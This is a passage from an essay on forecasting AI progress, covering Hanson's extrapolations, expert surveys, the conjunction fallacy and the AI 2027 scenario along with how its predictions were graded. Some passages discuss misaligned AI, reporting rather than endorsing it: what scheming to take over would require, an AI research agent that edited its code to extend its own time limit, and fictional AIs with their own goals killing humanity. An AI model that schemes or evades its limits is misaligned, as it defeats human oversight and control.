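People's answers also depend on the format of the question. Half of the respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing all tasks, and the other half gave the chance for given years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. So answers can differ by a factor of two even when both formats describe the same event at the same level of abstraction.

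### Hanson's question in a larger sample

The surveys also contain a more direct test of Hanson's idea, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates the 2016 answers as Hanson did. His informal sample of about 15 experts implied a median of 372 years, counting from 2020. The 107 usable answers from the 2016 survey implied 36 years, the same as the median when researchers estimated the date directly.

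Hanson suggested that the difference arose because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. He was partly right:

| Time in the field | Respondents in 2016 | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Newcomers may overrate recent progress. But if progress has accelerated, veterans will give a lower average rate because their average includes the slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their field was speeding up. The figure of 142 years is also very uncertain, because the most experienced group had only eight people.

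The choice of field gives Hanson a little more support. People who named a narrow field, such as robotics, gave answers that implied 44 years, while the answers of those who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32. Thinking about a particular field may have brought more obstacles to mind.

The 2023 results are harder to reconcile with his account. Answers to the question about researchers' own fields implied human-level performance in 19 years, sooner than the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about all tasks. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so Hanson could say that they hadn't yet met enough obstacles. But that would mean that long experience lengthens forecasts, and that asking a concrete question isn't enough to do so.

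### How the forecast has fared

Hanson's published timelines changed little in the decade after 2012. In his book *The Age of Em* he estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level at the past rate of progress. In October 2017 he wrote that advanced AI was several centuries away unless brain emulations (software copies of human brains) came first, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was at least a century away. In May 2022, after people had urged him to revise his view because of the new language models, he still thought advanced AI was "a long way off".

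In his post "AI Risk, Again" (March 2023), Hanson gave a somewhat different forecast. He expected the world economy to start growing much faster sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI or brain emulations. He based this on the history of economic growth, not on researchers' estimates. "The next few centuries" allows for an earlier arrival than "at least a century", but he presented the post as a restatement of his position.

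As of late 2026, no AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so Hanson's 2012 estimate of "at least a century" could still turn out to be true. But he derived it from a rate of progress that looks much too low for AI as a whole. At 5–10% every 20 years, AI should have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance since 2012. In that time, it has gone from writing mostly false sentences about short videos to completing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

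In his defence, Hanson had included the proviso that past experience would stop being a guide if the regime changed, and it did. Researchers now use large neural networks trained on enormous datasets, and far more people and money are involved. A new approach can also avoid the problems that veterans of an older one remember, which makes their list of obstacles a poor guide.

But the proviso only helps a forecaster who can recognise a change of regime, and in 2019 Hanson thought that the regime was still similar. His reason was that impressive demonstrations had set off surges of excitement about AI or automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s, and human-level AI had not followed. Three booms are a short record, though, and Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, would give the next one a (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20% chance of being different.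 That figure is very rough, but it is too high to ignore, and by 2016 most surveyed researchers and several of Hanson's own experts were reporting acceleration.

### Trends and obstacles

Hanson's own forecast was an extrapolation, so it does not follow that trend extrapolation, which he counts as a far-mode habit, beat attention to obstacles. Epoch AI, a research group, classes his forecast as an extrapolation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, and contrasts it with reasoning from first principles about things like the brain's computing power and the supply of training data. Hanson got his rate by asking about concrete problems, which is near mode, but he then assumed that the rate would stay constant for centuries, which is the kind of simple theory he warns against.

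Other trends have misled people in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky mentioned in the 2008 debate that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2008. His date was too early even though computers improved faster than he expected. A forecaster has to choose the right trend, and can't identify it just by thinking in near or far mode.

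Direct questions about all tasks, which Hanson trusted least, have so far produced more plausible dates than his extrapolation or the question about occupations. But this comparison covers only one technology during one boom, and anyone inclined to guess early would seem accurate right now.

Forecasts of specific tests can be checked sooner, and their record is mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* did worse. Their median forecast for the best AI's score on a test of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Both groups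 answered concrete questions about the next few years, so concreteness alone did not make their forecasts accurate.

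## Detailed scenarios of AI and what they add

A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how the future might go. Hanson's advice to think in near mode supports using scenarios, but his warning about inside views is an argument against them. Whether the detail helps depends on where it comes from and how people use it.

### Hanson's own scenario

In *The Age of Em* (Oxford University Press, June 2016), Hanson assumes that software copies of human brains ("ems") arrive before any other human-level AI. He then asks what standard results in economics, physics and other fields imply about a world full of ems. He usually takes the most likely answer to one question as the starting point for the next.

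In Hanson's scenario, an employer can copy an em as easily as any other software. Suppose an em lawyer costs $1 an hour to run and clients will pay $50 an hour. Anyone with a spare computer can profit by running another copy. As the copies multiply, the price of legal work falls, and copying stops being profitable only when the wage is down to about $1. He concludes that most ems earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Employers will also copy the best workers first, so most ems descend from a small number of very productive people. Ordinary humans can't live on such wages and have to rely on their investments.

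This argument depends on fairly free competition, since a law against copying could keep wages up. Otherwise it relies on little more than supply and demand, which economists have tested on ordinary markets, so it follows Hanson's rule "Test Near, Apply Far". It would also apply to any other AI that could do a lawyer's job and was cheap to copy.

The weak point of *The Age of Em* is its assumption that ems come before other human-level AI. As of late 2026, nobody can emulate a human brain, while AI systems trained on data already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Much of the book's detail, such as what ems with human personalities would do in their free time, now describes an unlikely future, however carefully Hanson derived it.

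### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Concrete thinking can also be as brief as asking how someone would actually do something. In *Near-mode thinking on AI*, Olli Järviniemi (2024) describes a forecast he got wrong because he hadn't asked this. A prediction market gave around a 25% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which he thought was too high. Then Google DeepMind's AI came within one point of gold at the 2024 contest, and the market jumped to 70%.

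Järviniemi blamed far mode. He had assumed that gold required "Real Intelligence", a general-purpose model stronger than any that then existed. He should have imagined DeepMind trying for it, and asked what methods it would use and how well they would work. DeepMind's system was narrower than he had expected. He concluded that the first system to do one impressive thing will often not be the first to do another.

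At the next contest, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level, with 35 points out of 42, using general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. DeepMind's 2024 system had worked mostly in a formal language and had taken up to three days on some problems. Järviniemi had originally supposed that winning gold would require a stronger general model, and in 2025 such models did win it. His mistake was to think that they were a long way off. Asking about DeepMind's methods would have made the 2024 result less surprising, but it might have led him to expect the wrong kind of system in 2025.

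Järviniemi also changed his mind about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it is waiting for a chance to take over. He had been confident that this would happen by default. Then he listed what a language model would need in order to do it:

- It would have to understand that its inputs are prompts written by people.
- It would have to know that it was in training, and what the training rewarded.
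- It would have to reason in this way whatever the prompt was about.
- It would have to avoid ever revealing the plan, even when testers tried to trick it.

The list persuaded Järviniemi that he had been overconfident. He also sketched a procedure for having AI do safety research, in which GPT-4 reads good papers, proposes 100 follow-up ideas, designs and runs experiments, and writes up the results. He expected the procedure to fail for dozens of reasons, but sketching it let him take the idea seriously. One commenter pointed to an existing prototype, The AI Scientist, which had tried to extend its own time limit by editing its code. Thinking in near mode made Järviniemi less worried about one danger and more hopeful about one remedy, so it doesn't push forecasts in any fixed direction.

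Another commenter, whose reply began "Too near!", found everything in the post sensible but thought the larger risks would come from the models after GPT-5 or GPT-6, once AIs understood their own situation. The commenter argued that an AI able to solve new problems would soon ask "what am I?" and "what do I want?" The criticism is fair, because people who study today's model closely can easily assume the next one will have the same limits. But Järviniemi's list is still useful for later models, since testers can check each new one for the abilities on it.

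### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, was published on 3 April 2025 and describes AI development month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AIs that do nearly all its programming by early 2027, and China steals one of them. The AIs speed up AI research so much that within about a year they surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. They also develop goals of their own. After warning signs appear, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months and adopts a safer design that works.

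Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They call the task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. They attempted it mainly because they thought writing out the whole picture would make people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and specific predictions would let everyone see years later who was right.

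Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a concrete story also gives critics something to build on or reject. It did so for Lunt, for example, who thought the scenario was "way off" and responded with rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*.

Lifland also liked the format because a story feels more real and urgent to readers than an abstract argument. This helps it get attention, but it is a problem if readers take the feeling as a sign that the story is likely.

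### Why detail persuades

In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

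To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other people to rate each statement separately on a scale from 1 to 9. They still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, by 5.6 to 3.5 on average. The error became less common when people had to choose which statement to bet $10 on (56% got it wrong), and less common still among graduate students with training in statistics who used the rating scale (36%). But expertise in the subject helped little. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms, an average of 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

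Professional forecasters also judge detailed scenarios more likely than their parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies this to futurism by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

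The arithmetic for a scenario is

chance of the whole story = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 if step 1 happens × … × chance of the last step if all the others happen.

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole story then has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may think the whole story is about as likely as each of its steps.

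How much added detail lowers a scenario's probability depends on how firmly each step follows from the last. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has an 82% chance. Hanson's conclusion about wages follows firmly from cheap copying and free competition, so it adds little doubt to his scenario for a reader who has accepted both.

### Multiplying the steps of *AI 2027*

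Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, applied this objection to the scenario soon after it came out. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he refers to the Linda experiment and calls the story a house of "improbable longshots". He supposes that it requires eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, so the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

Marcus is right that a story this specific is very unlikely to come true in full, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't dispute that. Lifland put the chance of the particular goals they gave their AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%, and told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. But Marcus's number is of very little use. If each of the eight steps had a 50% chance, the result would be 0.4%, a hundred million times larger than his. The steps also aren't independent,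 since an AI that is good at AI research makes the next, better AI more likely.

The total also understates the risk of the ending, because other stories could lead to it. AI could surpass people without a Chinese theft, and hostile AIs wouldn't need a biological weapon. Suppose the ten-step story has an 11% chance and nine quite different stories with the same ending have a 3% chance each. The ending then has a 38% chance, even though each story will probably turn out false.

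Kahneman and Lovallo warn that the most likely scenario need not give the most likely outcome, which is a more serious problem for the scenario's dates. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%.

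Most surprises also cause delay. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a largely sympathetic personal commentary by a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to a building plan that allows for no mishaps. Wars, tariffs and strict laws can slow AI down by more than a lucky discovery can speed it up. So 2027 could be the most likely year for superhuman AI even if the median, the date it is equally likely to arrive before or after, is around 2030 or 2031.

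Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. They kept 2027 partly because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and partly because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as a scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Detail can make a forecast harder to correct, because moving the events of a long story a year later means rewriting it, while changing one number in a model takes a moment.

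A scenario can be useful even when it is unlikely. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write an ending in which the world slowed AI down for much longer than a few months, giving it time to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the necessary international politics seem realistic. Hanson predicts that people in far mode will neglect feasibility, and in that mode it is easy to say that countries will cooperate. Trying to write the scene exposed the difficulty. Their failure doesn't prove that such cooperation is impossible, since they may have lacked imagination or political knowledge, but it identifies a problem for somebody to solve.

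### How the dates have held up

The predictions in *AI 2027* were specific enough to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress they could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion. In July 2026, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

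An average like this can hide the most important number. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the plot, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. The 65% average mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres.

Late in the year, that number rose sharply. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is rough and covers only one company, but events no longer look slower than predicted on the measure that matters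 most to the scenario.

The authors' forecasts changed considerably. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In November they forecast a later milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

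| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back the date of its predicted catastrophe. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that these reports contained substantial errors. The group then moved its forecasts earlier three times. Its November forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

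New measurements drove these revisions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's data on the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more trends, in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up their programmers. The story gave them a list of things to check, but they based their dates on the trends. Even so, they were badly surprised, because less than three months before the November update, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now estimate.

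Their critics have done no better. Marcus expected agents like OpenBrain's first research assistant to remain in a "just a demo" phase for years, but they are already speeding up research. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected it to be slower. Forecasters with excellent records on world politics, who usually rely on past cases, were among the furthest off. The scenario was too fast by a quarter or a third, which was a smaller error than many people made by expecting slower progress. However, its most dramatic predictions are for 2027 and later.

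### Which details help

The titles of two of Hanson's posts, "Beware Detached Detail" and "Details Avoid Bias" (2025), seem to conflict. "We Add Near, Average Far" (2012), in *Our Thinking*, suggests how to reconcile them. It discusses an experimental finding called the presenter's paradox. People preparing a presentation include everything favourable, as if the audience will add it all up. The audience averages instead, so a mildly good item weakens the impression made by a very good one. Hanson thinks presenters add because they are close to the details, while audiences average because they are paying less attention.

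Hanson therefore thinks audiences prefer futurists with one strong idea to those with many weak clues. This preference is a mistake, because several weak clues pointing the same way can together be strong evidence. Averaging might also help explain the Linda result. "Feminist" fits Linda well and "bank teller" fits her badly, so anyone who averages the two will rate the pair above "bank teller" alone.

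Hanson's clues are facts that people can already check, such as the cost of copying software or the methods a laboratory has published. Adding them can make a forecast more accurate. Adding an invented event, such as a theft from OpenBrain in early 2027, makes the story less likely because one more thing has to happen. Near-mode advice and warnings against detailed forecasts are compatible if people use facts to set their probabilities and invented events to look for obstacles. But Hanson admits that anyone who studies the future in detail soon runs out of strong principles and has to depend on weak clues.

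### Detail and fear

Hanson has also argued that detail changes how people feel about the future. In a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that after four decades around futurists, he has found most people vaguely optimistic until somebody shows them a distant future in plausible detail. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, as readers of *The Age of Em* did. They usually stay optimistic by believing that such things are only science fiction. Hanson thinks ChatGPT weakened that belief and frightened people into wanting regulation.

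Hanson argues that people would find any realistic future alarming. Human cultures have changed enormously in the past, and he expects change to become more than 50 times faster in the next century or so. Our descendants would soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. He worries that if people could see such changes coming, they would vote to stop them, as he thinks they did with nuclear energy, and that progress would then end.

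This is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice. If concrete thinking corrects the errors of far mode, people who become afraid after hearing the details are better informed than they were when they felt optimistic. Hanson can still argue that they undervalue change, but he can't easily argue that they saw the future more clearly before.

One reader replied that he and others who fear AI, including Yudkowsky, generally welcome new technology. They fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, and a more intelligent machine could do the same to us. Another reader noted that Hanson plays down the possibility that everyone dies by comparing AI to changing human cultures. Hanson added to his post that most people who told him they feared AI more than future humans couldn't explain much about why. That may well be true of most people, but the argument about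 less intelligent species is an explanation, and its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the future frightening.
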